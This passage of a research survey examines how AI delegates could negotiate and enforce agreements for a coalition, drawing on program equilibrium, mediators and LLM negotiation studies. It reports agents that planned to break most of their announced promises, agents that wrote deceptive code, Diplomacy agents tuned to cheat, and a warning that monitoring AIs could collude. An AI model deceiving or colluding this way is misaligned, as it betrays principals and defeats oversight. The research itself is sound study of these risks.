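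A more serious limitation is that the simulations assumed full compliance. The mechanism uses the parties' promises to calculate what each one owes, so if a member promises 2 and delivers nothing, the others are still bound to contribute. Heitzig and colleagues suggest that each country write its conditional promise into its own law. Matching laws would take effect together without a treaty, and in many countries citizens could go to court if their government broke its promise. Where courts are weak, the proposal relies on monitoring and sanctions, as any treaty would.

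### Promises written as code

If the parties write their promises as computer programs, each program can check the others before it acts. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) applies this to a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Both players submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. The texts match, so both cooperate. A player who submits anything else makes the other program defect, and then gets no more than mutual defection would give. Neither player gains by being the only one to change programs, a situation Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium.

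The idea extends to any number of players. Each program checks all the others, and if one differs, the rest hold its owner to the lowest payoff they can enforce. Tennenholtz proves that such programs can sustain any outcome of the original game that gives each player at least that lowest payoff.

The lowest payoff for the ten actors is 0. When seven refusals are enough, all ten could submit the same program, which names the seven who will refuse and gives in to the dominant actor if any of the ten texts differs. A named actor that changed its program would get 0 instead of 2, and an unnamed actor that did so would lose its 5. Nobody would gain by defecting, but the actors would still have to agree on which seven to name.

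The theorem assumes that every program finishes running, that everyone knows the payoffs, and that only one player deviates at a time. It also assumes that the submitted programs are final, so nine actors could not start again without the tenth even if they wanted to. That assumption removes the credibility problem of an all-or-nothing contract. Because the programs compare text, one extra space would trigger the punishment.

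*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) offers a less brittle approach, in which programs simulate one another. With some small probability, a program cooperates without checking what the other does. Otherwise it simulates the other program and responds to what that program does. The simulated program may run a simulation of its own, but eventually one of them cooperates without checking and the chain ends. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) shows why this is harder in larger groups. With three players, each program has two others to simulate, so the simulations can multiply faster than they finish. With ten players, each has nine others to simulate, and a naive version would be sure to finish only if every program cooperated without checking at least eight times in nine.

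Other programs look for mathematical proofs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies one that defects unless it can prove, within a set length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. No opponent can exploit this program, since it cooperates only when it has a valid proof. Two copies of it will cooperate if the length limit is high enough, even though each copy's choice depends on the other's. They can find the proof because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic which implies that if a system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself.

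### How much commitment can achieve in theory

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) allows commitments other than programs, such as contracts, advertisements or instructions to an agent. In one example, each divorcing spouse can hire either a flexible lawyer, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer, or a tough one, who never cooperates. Hiring the flexible lawyer is never worse for either spouse and is sometimes better.

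Conditional promises can contradict each other. If two shops each advertise that they will undercut the other's price by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by making each commitment respond to the other player's commitment rather than to the resulting action. They prove that for any two-player game with finitely many choices, there is a set of available commitments that can sustain every achievable pair of payoffs in which each player gets at least the minimum the other could hold it to. This holds even though each player may decline to commit and play the original game.

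Their result also covers outcomes chosen by lottery, which would help the ten actors decide who refuses. Each actor could submit a number between 0 and 1, and the fractional part of the sum would be used to pick seven of the ten. Nobody could bias the draw as long as one other actor chose at random. Each actor's expected payoff would be 2.9, the same as if the ten had shared the costs, but without payments between them.

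The main proof assumes two players who know each other's payoffs and whose commitments can respond reliably to one another. Kalai and colleagues say the technique extends to larger groups if the other players can coordinate to punish a defector. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends the approach to players with private information, by letting them commit to reveal that information only under certain conditions. All these settings have a great many equilibria, so players still need to talk beforehand to settle on one.

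### Handing the decision to a mediator

Members can also let a mediator act for them. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) defines a mediated game as one in which each player chooses an action and whether to delegate. The mediator may choose new actions for players who delegate, and its choice can depend on what the other players do. It has no power over players who do not delegate.

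Mediators can address a weakness of Tennenholtz's theorem, which does not consider several members defecting together. *Strong mediated equilibrium* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2009) shows that a mediator can make good outcomes stable against deviations by whole groups in a wide range of games. The ten actors could use a mediator that draws seven of them by lot to refuse the dominant actor's terms if all ten delegate. If anyone stays out, the mediator gives in on behalf of those who delegated. An actor that stays out alone gets 0 instead of an expected 2.9. Even nine actors that left together and organised their own refusal would average about 2.7, so no breakaway group could make all its members better off.

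This works only if the mediator reliably follows a plan announced in advance and has the power to act for those who delegate to it. An AI mediator that could only recommend a refusal would lack that power.

### Why nobody committing remains an equilibrium

None of these tools rules out failure. Duclaux and colleagues prove that every equilibrium without randomisation in the original game remains an equilibrium when programs can read one another. If nine of ten actors submit programs that give in regardless of what they read, the tenth can't change the result with any program. Nor can it change the result by delegating alone to a mediator that acts only when all ten delegate, or by making a conditional offer when nobody else has offered anything.

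As with an ordinary assurance contract, pessimism about whether others will join is enough to keep everyone out, so members might still need a sponsor's bonus or an agreement beforehand to commit together.

The tools also depend on how much members can see. Duclaux and colleagues consider players who can swap one program for another that behaves differently but looks the same to the opponent. If both players can do this, the only stable outcomes without randomisation are those of the original game, so conditional promises achieve nothing. Testing a program from outside does not help if the program can detect the test. A coalition would be in this position if its members could read one another's published promises but could not see their actual dealings with the dominant actor.

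Duclaux and colleagues found that greater transparency led to more cooperation in their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments. They regard this as a danger because AI systems assigned to check one another could use the same transparency to collude against the people relying on them.

### Language models that read each other's programs

Until recently, work on program equilibrium was mostly theory about programs that people had written by hand. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models could read and write such programs. They gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and 84 percent when they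 also scrambled almost all the other names in the code. Models did worse on strategies that involved chance.

The researchers then had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other, revising them over ten rounds after seeing the opponent's previous code. They told some agents to maximise their own payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents more and wrote code designed to mislead them, but did not substantially outperform them. The honest agents lost only a moderate amount to the others. After the first round, the programs themselves read the opponent's code much less, and the agents relied more on what had happened in earlier rounds.

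Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated a population in which the more successful types spread. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, both an honest population and a deceptive one were stable. In a more complex game about collecting coins, the pure payoff maximisers took over completely. Being able to read code therefore did not guarantee cooperation, and the result depended on the game and the initial mix of types.

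In all of these games, there were two players, and each could read all of the other's code. In a coalition of ten, each member would have to judge nine other programs. If it judged each with 88 percent accuracy and its errors were independent, it would judge all nine correctly less than a third of the time. Current models are considerably stronger than those in the study, which should help them read code but may also help them write code that misleads. A coalition could reduce the risk of misjudgment by requiring every member to use the same short, standard program. *CoopEval* (2026) has since tested language models with mediators and contracts.

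## How well can AI delegates negotiate an agreement among many parties?

Assurance contracts and conditional promises let members bind themselves to terms, but someone has to find the terms first. Ten actors resisting a dominant actor might have to settle who refuses what, for how long, and who compensates the members that lose most. AI delegates could do this in four steps. First, each delegate learns what its principal wants. The delegates then exchange offers, directly or through a mediator. Next, software searches for a package that everyone would accept. Finally, each delegate takes the package back to its principal for approval.

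### From a principal's wishes to an approved package

A delegate has to know which outcomes its principal prefers, how strongly, and what the worst acceptable deal is. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform that interviews people to gather their views. Each user's agent keeps a written memory of what it has learned. When a discussion opens on a new topic, the agent can interview the user again or write an opinion from memory without asking.

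Opinions were more alike when users skipped the second interview, which covered the topic under discussion. Opinions written from memory had an average similarity of 0.745 to others in the same discussion, compared with 0.649 for those that followed a topic interview, on a scale where identical texts score 1. In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions written from memory began with the same phrase. Agents with longer profiles of their users did not write more distinctive opinions. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who complete an interview may differ from those who don't. Still, the pattern suggests that the agents were filling gaps with the model's usual answer. If fifty delegates did this, a coalition would look more united than it was, and its members would find out only when they saw the final package.

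Once the delegates know what to ask for, they have to exchange offers. With fifty parties, a mediator cuts the number of conversations from 1,225 between pairs to 50. Separate deals between pairs can also undo one another. If two members agree on a short refusal, a third that wanted a long one may drop out, and the first two have to start again. A mediator that hears from every member can anticipate this conflict.

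AI mediators can hold all these conversations at once. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) reports two controlled studies in which an AI system privately prepared people for talks about a conflict between roommates. Participants' ratings of how well it prepared them were broadly comparable to ratings for professional human mediators. The studies measured only short-term impressions, and a dispute between roommates is very different from a trade war.

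Parties search for a package by trading concessions across issues. If one member cares mostly about how long the refusal lasts and another about who pays for it, each can concede the issue it cares less about. Five issues with four options each allow 1,024 packages, and ten such issues allow more than a million. A computer could score them all almost instantly if it knew every member's preferences. In the buyer–seller disputes studied in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), AI mediators suggested such trade-offs significantly more often than human mediators. The search becomes harder when parties commit to one action at a time instead of a whole package. In *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data*, Benac, Ma and colleagues (2026) built games of this type from a climate negotiation exercise and found that no solving method was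 best in all of them.

Principals keep control when they must approve a delegate's offers, but they can spoil good ones. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each person valued the colours differently and could use an assistant based on Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash. In one game the assistant suggested moves that the person could change, in another it commented on the person's own plans, and in a third it acted as a delegate, without asking for approval.

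In an earlier experiment, groups without AI captured about 54 percent of the possible gains. Access to the delegate raised that share by 8.4 percentage points, while the other two versions added 2.6 points or less. Even the delegate's effect was not statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. People who could edit the AI's offers often moved them back towards cautious swaps that looked even. Yet more people preferred the version that only made suggestions (44 percent) than the delegate (19 percent).

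Players had sixty seconds per turn, and the AI used about ten of them, so haste probably explains some of the bad edits. Governments would have more time but would be less willing to give up the final decision. Zhu and colleagues suggest letting a delegate act unless its principal vetoes the move within a set time. A coalition could instead ask its members to approve only the finished package, rather than edit every offer along the way.

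### Why fast negotiators can still miss good deals

Forethought concedes that a party can sometimes gain by misleading a mediator. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that this problem has no general solution. They showed that no procedure for trade between a buyer and a seller can guarantee every worthwhile deal if both sides take part voluntarily, both do best by being honest, and no outsider adds money. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) cite the theorem as background to their experiments in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*.

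Suppose a seller's lowest acceptable price is either 0 or 80, and a buyer's highest is either 20 or 100. Each possibility is equally likely, and each side knows only its own limit. The table shows what a trade would be worth to the two together.

| | Buyer will pay up to 20 | Buyer will pay up to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller will accept 0 | 20 | 100 |
| Seller needs 80 | No worthwhile trade | 20 |

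A procedure that always completes the three worthwhile trades must set a price of at most 20 in the top-left case and at least 80 in the bottom-right case. Only the price in the top-right case is still open.

A buyer who would pay 100 can pretend that its limit is 20. It then trades only when the seller will accept 0, which is half the time, and pays 20 or less, so its average gain is at least 40. An honest buyer gains at most 20 when the seller needs 80, which adds at most 10 to its average. For honesty to be worthwhile, the buyer must therefore gain at least 60 when the seller will accept 0, so the price in that case can be at most 40. By the same reasoning, a seller who would accept 0 but could claim to need 80 will be honest only if the price is at least 60.

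A price can't be both below 40 and above 60, so at least one side will want to bluff. If both bluff, and the buyer claims a limit of 20 while the seller claims to need 80, they miss out on a trade worth 100.

Faster delegates would only reach the same impasse sooner, because this argument doesn't depend on time. If the buyer paid 40 in the top-right case and an outside sponsor added 20, neither side would lose by being honest, and the sponsor would pay an average of 5 per negotiation. A fixed price of 20 would also end the bluffing, but a seller who needs 80 would then never sell, even to a buyer willing to pay 100. Proof of each side's true limit would remove the problem. The problem also goes away if each side has only two possible limits and the limits are close enough together, but Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that it never goes away when limits can fall anywhere within overlapping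 ranges.

In larger groups, it can take more compensation to get members to report their losses honestly. Suppose again that the dominant actor's retreat is worth 5 to each member and requires every member to refuse. This time, each member loses either 1 or 7 by refusing, with equal probability, and only that member knows which. Members that would lose 7 need at least 2 in compensation from the others, so a member that would lose 1 may claim it would lose 7 to be compensated as well.

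With two members, this lie makes the deal collapse if the other member's cost really is 7, because refusing then looks like a bad idea. Joint refusal gains 3 on average, exactly enough to leave neither member with a reason to lie. With ten members, refusing is worthwhile as long as no more than six have the high cost, so a false claim lowers the chance of a deal only from 91 to 75 percent. Making honesty worthwhile for everyone would take about 22 on average, but joint refusal produces only about 11. An AI mediator could do this calculation instantly but would have no way to cover the shortfall.

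### What AI agents have shown in talks between two parties

Most tests of negotiating skill involve two parties. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) compared nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba with perfectly rational negotiators. A buyer and a seller bargained over the quantity and total price of a supply contract. Only the buyer knew how strong demand was, but the seller's costs were public and a deal was always worthwhile, so the theorem's obstacle did not arise.

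The agents agreed 98.9 percent of the time and captured 95.4 percent of the possible gains. They needed 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for the rational benchmark. The strongest models, GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max, took the most rounds but captured 98.9 percent of the gains. The extra rounds add little delay when each takes seconds, but the delay would matter if a person had to approve every offer.

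The weakest models in each company's range, such as GPT-4o-mini, accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of negotiations. The rate was 0.6 percent for the middle models and zero for the strongest. A coalition that lets members bring their own delegates would therefore need a simple automatic check that no member signs a deal that leaves it worse off than it would be without one.

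Reaching an agreement is easier for AI agents than using information well. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), a Salesforce study, had agents negotiate a car purchase with ten terms, including price, delivery and warranty. In some trials, an agent received a ranked summary of the other side's priorities. The main experiments used Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, with 100 trials per condition, and a replication used DeepSeek-R1.

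The informed agents' reasoning showed that they understood the other side's priorities early and accurately, but they did not profit from it. When only the seller had the summary, the buyer's average result rose by 0.069 on a scale from 0 (the point of walking away) to 1 (the ideal deal). The seller's result fell by 0.044, and the share of negotiations that failed rose from 13 to 22 percent. The seller tended to give the buyer what it wanted without asking for enough in return. The final price depended much more on the first price mentioned than on how much either side cared about price.

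Cosentino and colleagues then required both agents to state, before every offer, what they would give and what they wanted in exchange. Among informed agents, this raised the failure rate from 13 to 20 percent without making the deals more efficient. A central mediator might do better because it could search whole packages instead of relying on each agent to plan a sequence of trades, but the experiment did not test this.

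Bergemann and colleagues found more strategic behaviour in a simpler setting. Five frontier models haggled over the price of a single item in 15,000 negotiations, each playing both buyer and seller against the others. The most successful model opened far from its limit and conceded gradually, and it had both the largest share of the gains and the highest rate of agreement. The most accommodating model did worst as a buyer on both measures. These results fit the theorem's implication that delegates have reasons to misstate their limits, because the model with the most exaggerated opening demands did best.

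A friendly manner can help AI agents reach a deal. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which 253 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini, took part in about 120,000 negotiations over the sale of a chair, a lease and a job offer. Agents whose instructions stressed warmth reached agreement more often and, in the lease and job negotiations, earned more points overall. When negotiations ended in a deal, however, warm agents earned less and dominant ones claimed more.

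For a coalition that gains nothing unless it forms, the extra agreements are probably worth the weaker terms. But a member choosing its own delegate may prefer a tough one while hoping the others send friendly ones. If every member reasons this way, all the delegates will be tough, which is the combination most likely to fail. One small model played every part in the competition, so the results show how instructions change outcomes for that model, but not whether stronger models would respond the same way.

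### What happens when there are more than two

High rates of agreement between two agents do not guarantee success with three. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) tested two models and found that a fixed format for offers and replies raised success in two-party bargaining to 100 percent, from about 97 percent for one model and 93 percent for the other. When three parties had to divide resources fairly, they succeeded in only 4.2 percent of trials. Albayaydh and Zhao treat the three-party task as a failed experiment, so the result shows how easily such systems break but is a poor estimate of what three capable agents could do.

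*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested agents that had no conflicts of interest. Groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents had 50 rounds to settle on the same number between 0 and 50, and no number was better for any agent than another. In each round, the agents proposed numbers, explained their choices and voted on whether to stop. A run succeeded if all the agents settled on a number that one of them had held at the start.

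The agents succeeded in 41.6 percent of 600 runs. The rate fell from 46.6 percent for groups of four to 33.3 percent for groups of sixteen, and most failures occurred because the agents ran out of time. Of the two models tested, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B succeeded in 15.8 percent of runs and the larger Qwen3-14B in 67.4 percent. Telling the larger model that saboteurs might be present, when there were none, reduced its success rate from 75.4 to 59.1 percent, and success collapsed when a single saboteur was actually present.

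Both models are tiny by current standards, and the gap between them suggests that stronger ones would do much better. The task also needs no intelligence, since every agent could simply adopt the lowest number proposed in the first round. A classical result in computing guarantees that suitable algorithms can reach agreement if fewer than a third of participants misbehave. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) shows that language-model agents can fail even when far fewer do. A coalition should therefore use ordinary software to count votes and confirm final terms, and language models to find out what members want and draft proposals.

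*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test to a coalition's actual problem. Five parties negotiated over a proposed project with five issues, each with four options. To pass, a package of one option per issue needed four of the five votes within 15 rounds. Two parties drove a hard bargain, two were keen to agree, and the fifth secretly wanted the talks to fail. Every game had at least one package that met the minimum demands of the other four parties.

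The results varied widely by model. In the table, "reasoning" means that the model worked through the problem before answering, and an agreement is invalid if a party accepted less than its own minimum.

| Model playing all five parties | Agreement | Invalid agreements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini, reasoning | 95.5% | 14.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reasoning | 94.5% | 0.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, reasoning | 47.0% | 0.0% |
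| Grok-4.1-Fast, reasoning | 41.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini, no reasoning | 99.5% | 67.8% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast, no reasoning | 66.5% | 45.9% |

With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, five agents almost always reached a valid deal, even when one of them worked against it. Models agreed more often without reasoning, largely because they gave away too much. Gemini and Grok respected their minimums but held out for more. Their hard bargainers rejected 72 to 81 percent of the proposals that already met their demands, and the negotiations ran out of time.

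Sarker and colleagues also let agents rate one another's trustworthiness after each game and carry the ratings into the next one. By the fifth game, Gemini and Grok agents gave the saboteur their lowest rating in at least 82.5 percent of assessments. The ratings alone did not significantly increase agreement. When the agents also received instructions on how to use the ratings, Grok's agreement rate rose from 45.5 to as much as 68.5 percent in games with only one hard bargainer, though Gemini benefited less.

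AI delegates can reach agreement often and still make bad agreements. *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) simulated six countries that negotiated tariffs and shares of one another's markets over several years. Each country could supply only a limited amount, and a larger share for one supplier meant smaller shares for its rivals. A language model told only to reason step by step reached agreement 75 percent of the time, but the countries' economies ended with an average score of 57.1 out of 100. An agent that studied how its earlier deals had turned out scored 68.8. Members of a coalition could make the same mistake if they agreed to buy from one another instead of from the dominant actor and then found that nobody could supply enough.

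There is less evidence on whether an AI mediator helps larger groups bargain. *ProMediate* (2025) tested mediators in simulated negotiations. In the harder cases, a mediator designed to judge when and how to step in increased consensus by 10.65 percent, compared with 7.01 percent for a generic mediator. Because the parties were simulated, this is weak evidence of how governments or companies would respond. The largest group in any of these experiments had sixteen members, who had nothing to bargain over, and no experiment had close to fifty parties bargaining over a single package.

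### Agreeing on a common statement

The strongest evidence for AI mediation among people comes from a different task, drafting a statement that a divided group can endorse. The best-known system is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Each participant writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. One language model drafts many possible group statements, for example 32, and another predicts how each participant would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes and presents the winner. Participants then criticize it, and the system repeats the process to produce a revised statement.

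The original study, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), involved 5,734 participants. They preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) puts the share who preferred the AI's statements at just over 56 percent, a modest advantage. Groups were also less divided afterwards. Tessler and colleagues report that the simulated election contributed most to the system's success. The AI produced a statement in seconds, while human mediators needed several minutes.

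The participants worked in small groups and had little reason to misrepresent their views, because endorsing a statement had no consequences for them. Coalition members bargaining over who bears the losses from a refusal would have a strong reason to do so. The method could still help a coalition settle its aims before it negotiates over money and risk.

*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) points out that the system's voting rule can override a minority to satisfy even a slight majority. The 2024 study found that minority opinions did influence the statements, but only on average. A coalition that needs all ten members cannot let six outvote the other four, so it would need a rule that protects every member in every case.

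Habermolt extends the idea by removing people from the discussion. Its agents write candidate statements themselves, rank one another's and update the result whenever a user corrects an opinion. Low and colleagues compared this method with nine others on ten discussions, using language models as judges. No method was best at both writing statements the agents recognised as their own and writing statements specific enough for a policymaker to act on. A coalition's agreement must specify who will refuse what and from which date, and broad support is hardest to keep on those details.

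## Do AI agents keep their agreements, and what makes them?

After delegates agree on a package, each member still has to carry out its part, and language models often break their promises when nothing enforces them. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told each of nine models what it had publicly announced it would do in a game, then let it choose its move in private. With three to five players, the models departed from the announcement in 56.6 percent of scenarios. However, the researchers wrote the announcements, so the models had not chosen the promises they broke.

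In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), AI agents made their own promises. In each of ten rounds, agents in groups of five wrote private plans, announced their moves, acted, and then saw what everyone had done. How often they broke their promises depended heavily on the game. GPT-5.2 broke 96.7 percent of its promises in a game where diners split a restaurant bill equally, so each gains by ordering the expensive dish at the others' cost. It broke only 15.3 percent in a game where everyone's reward depends on whoever makes the least effort, and Claude Opus 4.6 broke none in that game. Where broken promises were most common, the agents had planned more than 90 percent of them before making the announcement.

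The ten-actor example resembles the restaurant game when seven refusals are enough and the minimum-effort game when all ten are necessary. Broken promises are therefore probably a smaller danger to a coalition that needs every member.

A broken promise doesn't always harm the group. In the restaurant game, Llama 4 Maverick agents broke 98.4 percent of their promises by announcing the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one, yet they earned more than the GPT-5.2 groups. In mixed groups, some models treated announcements as commitments and others as empty talk, which opened gaps in earnings that lasted all ten rounds. Coalition members who each bring their own AI delegate could have the same misunderstanding.

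Agents may also drop a promise because somebody tells them to. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tested this in group chats, where only the party that received a promise should be able to release the agent from it. Larger models and those that reason before answering dropped promises when anyone directly told them to. Smaller models kept promises even after the right party had released them. The paper recommends giving agents an explicit rule about who may release them and having them keep a ledger of their outstanding promises. Without such a rule, an outsider who got into a coalition's chat might persuade an agent to drop its pledge with one message.

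### Two players against a stubborn third

Two older lines of research used agents trained by trial and error for a single game. Their results are a poor guide to how a current language model would behave, but they show clearly why alliances fail and what difference contracts make.

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, studied three-player games in which any gain for one player is a loss for the others. If one player is stubborn, meaning that it never changes its strategy, the other two might do better by working together against it, but they may face a social dilemma. Both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, yet a player may still defect out of greed, because it gains more by exploiting a partner than by cooperating, or out of fear, because cooperating alone would leave it worse off than if neither had cooperated.

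Hughes and colleagues call this an alliance dilemma. They generated 1,000 simple games at random and found that a stubborn player could create this dilemma in 54 percent of them. It was more common when the player's moves were more predictable.

In their Matching game, each of three players chooses A or B. If all three choose the same letter, each gets 1/3. If one player differs from the other two, it gets nothing and they get 1/2 each. When the stubborn player always chooses A, each of the others faces these payoffs:

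| Choice | Payoff if the partner chooses B | Payoff if the partner chooses A |
|---|---|---|
| B | 1/2 | 0 |
| A | 1/2 | 1/3 |

If both choose B, they get 1/2 each and the stubborn player gets nothing. But choosing A is just as good when the partner chooses B and better when it doesn't, so a player with any doubt about its partner has reason to choose A. By contrast, when all ten actors must refuse, each needs to be only a little over 60 percent sure of the rest. Unless they started out allied, the learning agents ended up choosing A and getting 1/3 each, and the stubborn player kept its 1/3 without making any threats or offers.

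The team then added contracts to a longer game called Gifting. Three players start with five chips each. On every turn, a player either gives one chip to another player or throws one away. Whoever has the most chips at the end wins a prize of 1, and players who tie for first share it. If everyone throws chips away, all three tie and get 1/3 each. Two players who swap chips can get 1/2 each, but either can take a chip and give nothing back. The learning agents soon stopped giving, and they could not become reliable partners by themselves. But when the researchers replaced one of them with a program that copied another agent's behaviour, the copied agent learned to give in response to this reliable partner.

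With contracts, each player could propose a partner and the action each of the two would take. If two players proposed the same contract, the game made them carry it out. When only two of the three agents could sign contracts, they consistently shared the prize and the third got nothing. When all three could sign, they competed for partners and their rewards became erratic. Contracts therefore allowed a pair to unite but did not determine which pair, so a dominant actor able to sign them could be one of the two.

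Hughes and colleagues also tried fining agents that broke a contract instead of forcing them to comply. Early in training, the agents played randomly and broke so many contracts that they would have learned never to sign any, so the researchers had to push them into making offers. The agents first signed pointless agreements to throw chips away, and only later signed agreements to give chips. They gave less than agents that were forced to comply, probably because they still broke some contracts.

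The results of these games show that contracts can unite two players against a third. Because all three players began with equal resources, the results don't show that weak players can hold out against a strong one.

### Broken promises in Diplomacy

*Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) studied AI agents playing Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. One player's army can support another's attack, so players gain by coordinating, but the rules don't enforce their promises. The researchers took agents that had learned to play without communicating and let pairs of them agree on contracts for the next turn. The agents simulated how the game might unfold under different deals and looked for ones that balanced both sides' gains.

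When the game enforced contracts, agents that could agree on both players' exact moves won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that didn't negotiate. Peace contracts, which only barred the two players from attacking each other, gave an advantage of up to 56 percent. The advantage grew with the number of potential negotiating partners.

The researchers then stopped enforcing the contracts. Agents that counted on their partners to keep promises, but broke their own whenever that looked advantageous, won two to three times as often as honest negotiators.

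*AI for the board game Diplomacy* (Bachrach and Kramár, 2022) describes two defences against agents that break contracts. In the milder one, agents refused all further deals with any player that had broken a contract with them, which reduced the cheats' advantage and sometimes eliminated it. In the harsher one, sanctioning agents responded to a breach by giving equal weight to lowering the cheat's chance of winning and raising their own. When most players were sanctioning agents, the cheats won less often than the sanctioning agents.

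Finally, Kramár and colleagues tuned an agent to keep its agreements until the immediate gain from cheating was large and the other players were too weak to retaliate effectively. Against six sanctioning agents, it kept 99.8 percent of its peace contracts and won 1.7 percent more often than they did. With contracts over exact moves, it kept 99.7 percent and won 1.0 percent more often. When it broke peace contracts, it did so at turn 82 on average, in games that lasted about 101 turns. It won 53 percent of the games in which it cheated.

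A record of keeping 99.8 percent of contracts would be less reassuring in a coalition against a dominant actor, because resistance may depend on one decisive refusal, and a member that had kept every earlier agreement could defect at that point. Sanctions deterred cheating in Diplomacy because players usually had many turns left in which to retaliate. A dominant actor could offer to protect a defector from the other members' retaliation.

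Agents that sanction cheaters give up some of their own chance of winning. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of sanctioning agents was close to stable, but its members still had some incentive to stop punishing or start cheating. They suggest that playing repeatedly against the same opponents might help.

### Four mechanisms for current models

*CoopEval* compares mechanisms for getting language models to cooperate. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4o and the small Qwen3-30B, and told each to maximise its own points. The models played four social dilemmas against every combination of opponents. Without any of these mechanisms, all but GPT-4o, the oldest, defected almost every time. Earlier studies had linked this behaviour to reasoning models in particular, but *CoopEval* found it whether or not a model reasoned before answering.

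One of the four games was the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player got 2 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 3 and the other got 0. The mechanisms changed this game in different ways:

- **Repetition.** The same players meet again, with an 80 percent chance of another round each time. Defecting against a cooperator gains 1 immediately. If the partner then defects for good, the defector loses 1 in each later round, and it can expect four of those.
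- **Reputation.** Players change partners every round but can see a new partner's recent record. A detailed version also shows how that partner's earlier partners had behaved, which helps to tell an unprovoked defection from a justified one.
- **Mediation.** Players can delegate to a mediator with a published plan. If both do, for example, it cooperates for both, but if only one does, it defects on that player's behalf. A player whose partner delegates then gets 2 by delegating too, and at most 1 otherwise.
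- **Contracts.** Players agree on payments that depend on what each one does. If a defector must pay 2 to a partner who cooperates, defecting against a cooperator brings in 1 instead of 3. Cooperating is then the best choice whatever the partner does.

For mediation and contracts, the models wrote the proposals themselves and voted on them. Each model then decided whether to delegate to the winning mediator or accept the winning contract.

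The table gives the average payoff under each mechanism, where 0 percent means everyone defects and 100 percent means everyone cooperates. The middle column covers the only three-player game, in which each player decides whether to contribute to a shared pool.

| Mechanism | All four games | Three-player game | All four games, after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 3% | 2% |
| Detailed reputation | 23% | 10% | Not tested |
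| Simple reputation | 32% | 17% | Not tested |
| Repetition | 59% | 33% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 47% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 88% | 100% |

In theory, all of these mechanisms can sustain full cooperation, so the differences come from how the models used them. Reputation worked poorly, and extra information made it work worse. Models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record. In their reasoning, they often focused on their uncertainty about what the other player intended.

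Contracts averaged 78 percent in the two-player games and were the only mechanism that did better with three players. Mediation fell from 77 percent with two players to 47 percent with three, partly because GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 often proposed mediators that gave the players no stable reason to delegate. These results favour binding payments over mediators for a coalition, but there was only one three-player game, so the differences may reflect its rules as well as the number of players.

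Some models lost out under contracts despite the high average. In the three-player game, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have had if nobody had contributed, while Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 each player would have had from full cooperation. Both figures varied widely between runs. *CoopEval* describes Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts, and a principal would not want a delegate that secured cooperation at the principal's expense.

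*CoopEval* also simulated users repeatedly switching to the models that earned the most. Every model started with an equal share of the population, and higher earners gained share over 1,000 steps. Without a mechanism, this selection removed the remaining cooperators because defectors exploited them. With repetition, mediation or contracts, selection favored cooperators. Under a good contract, for example, defectors lose points and models that cooperate with one another do well. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate even to a good mediator, so mediation worked better as their shares shrank.

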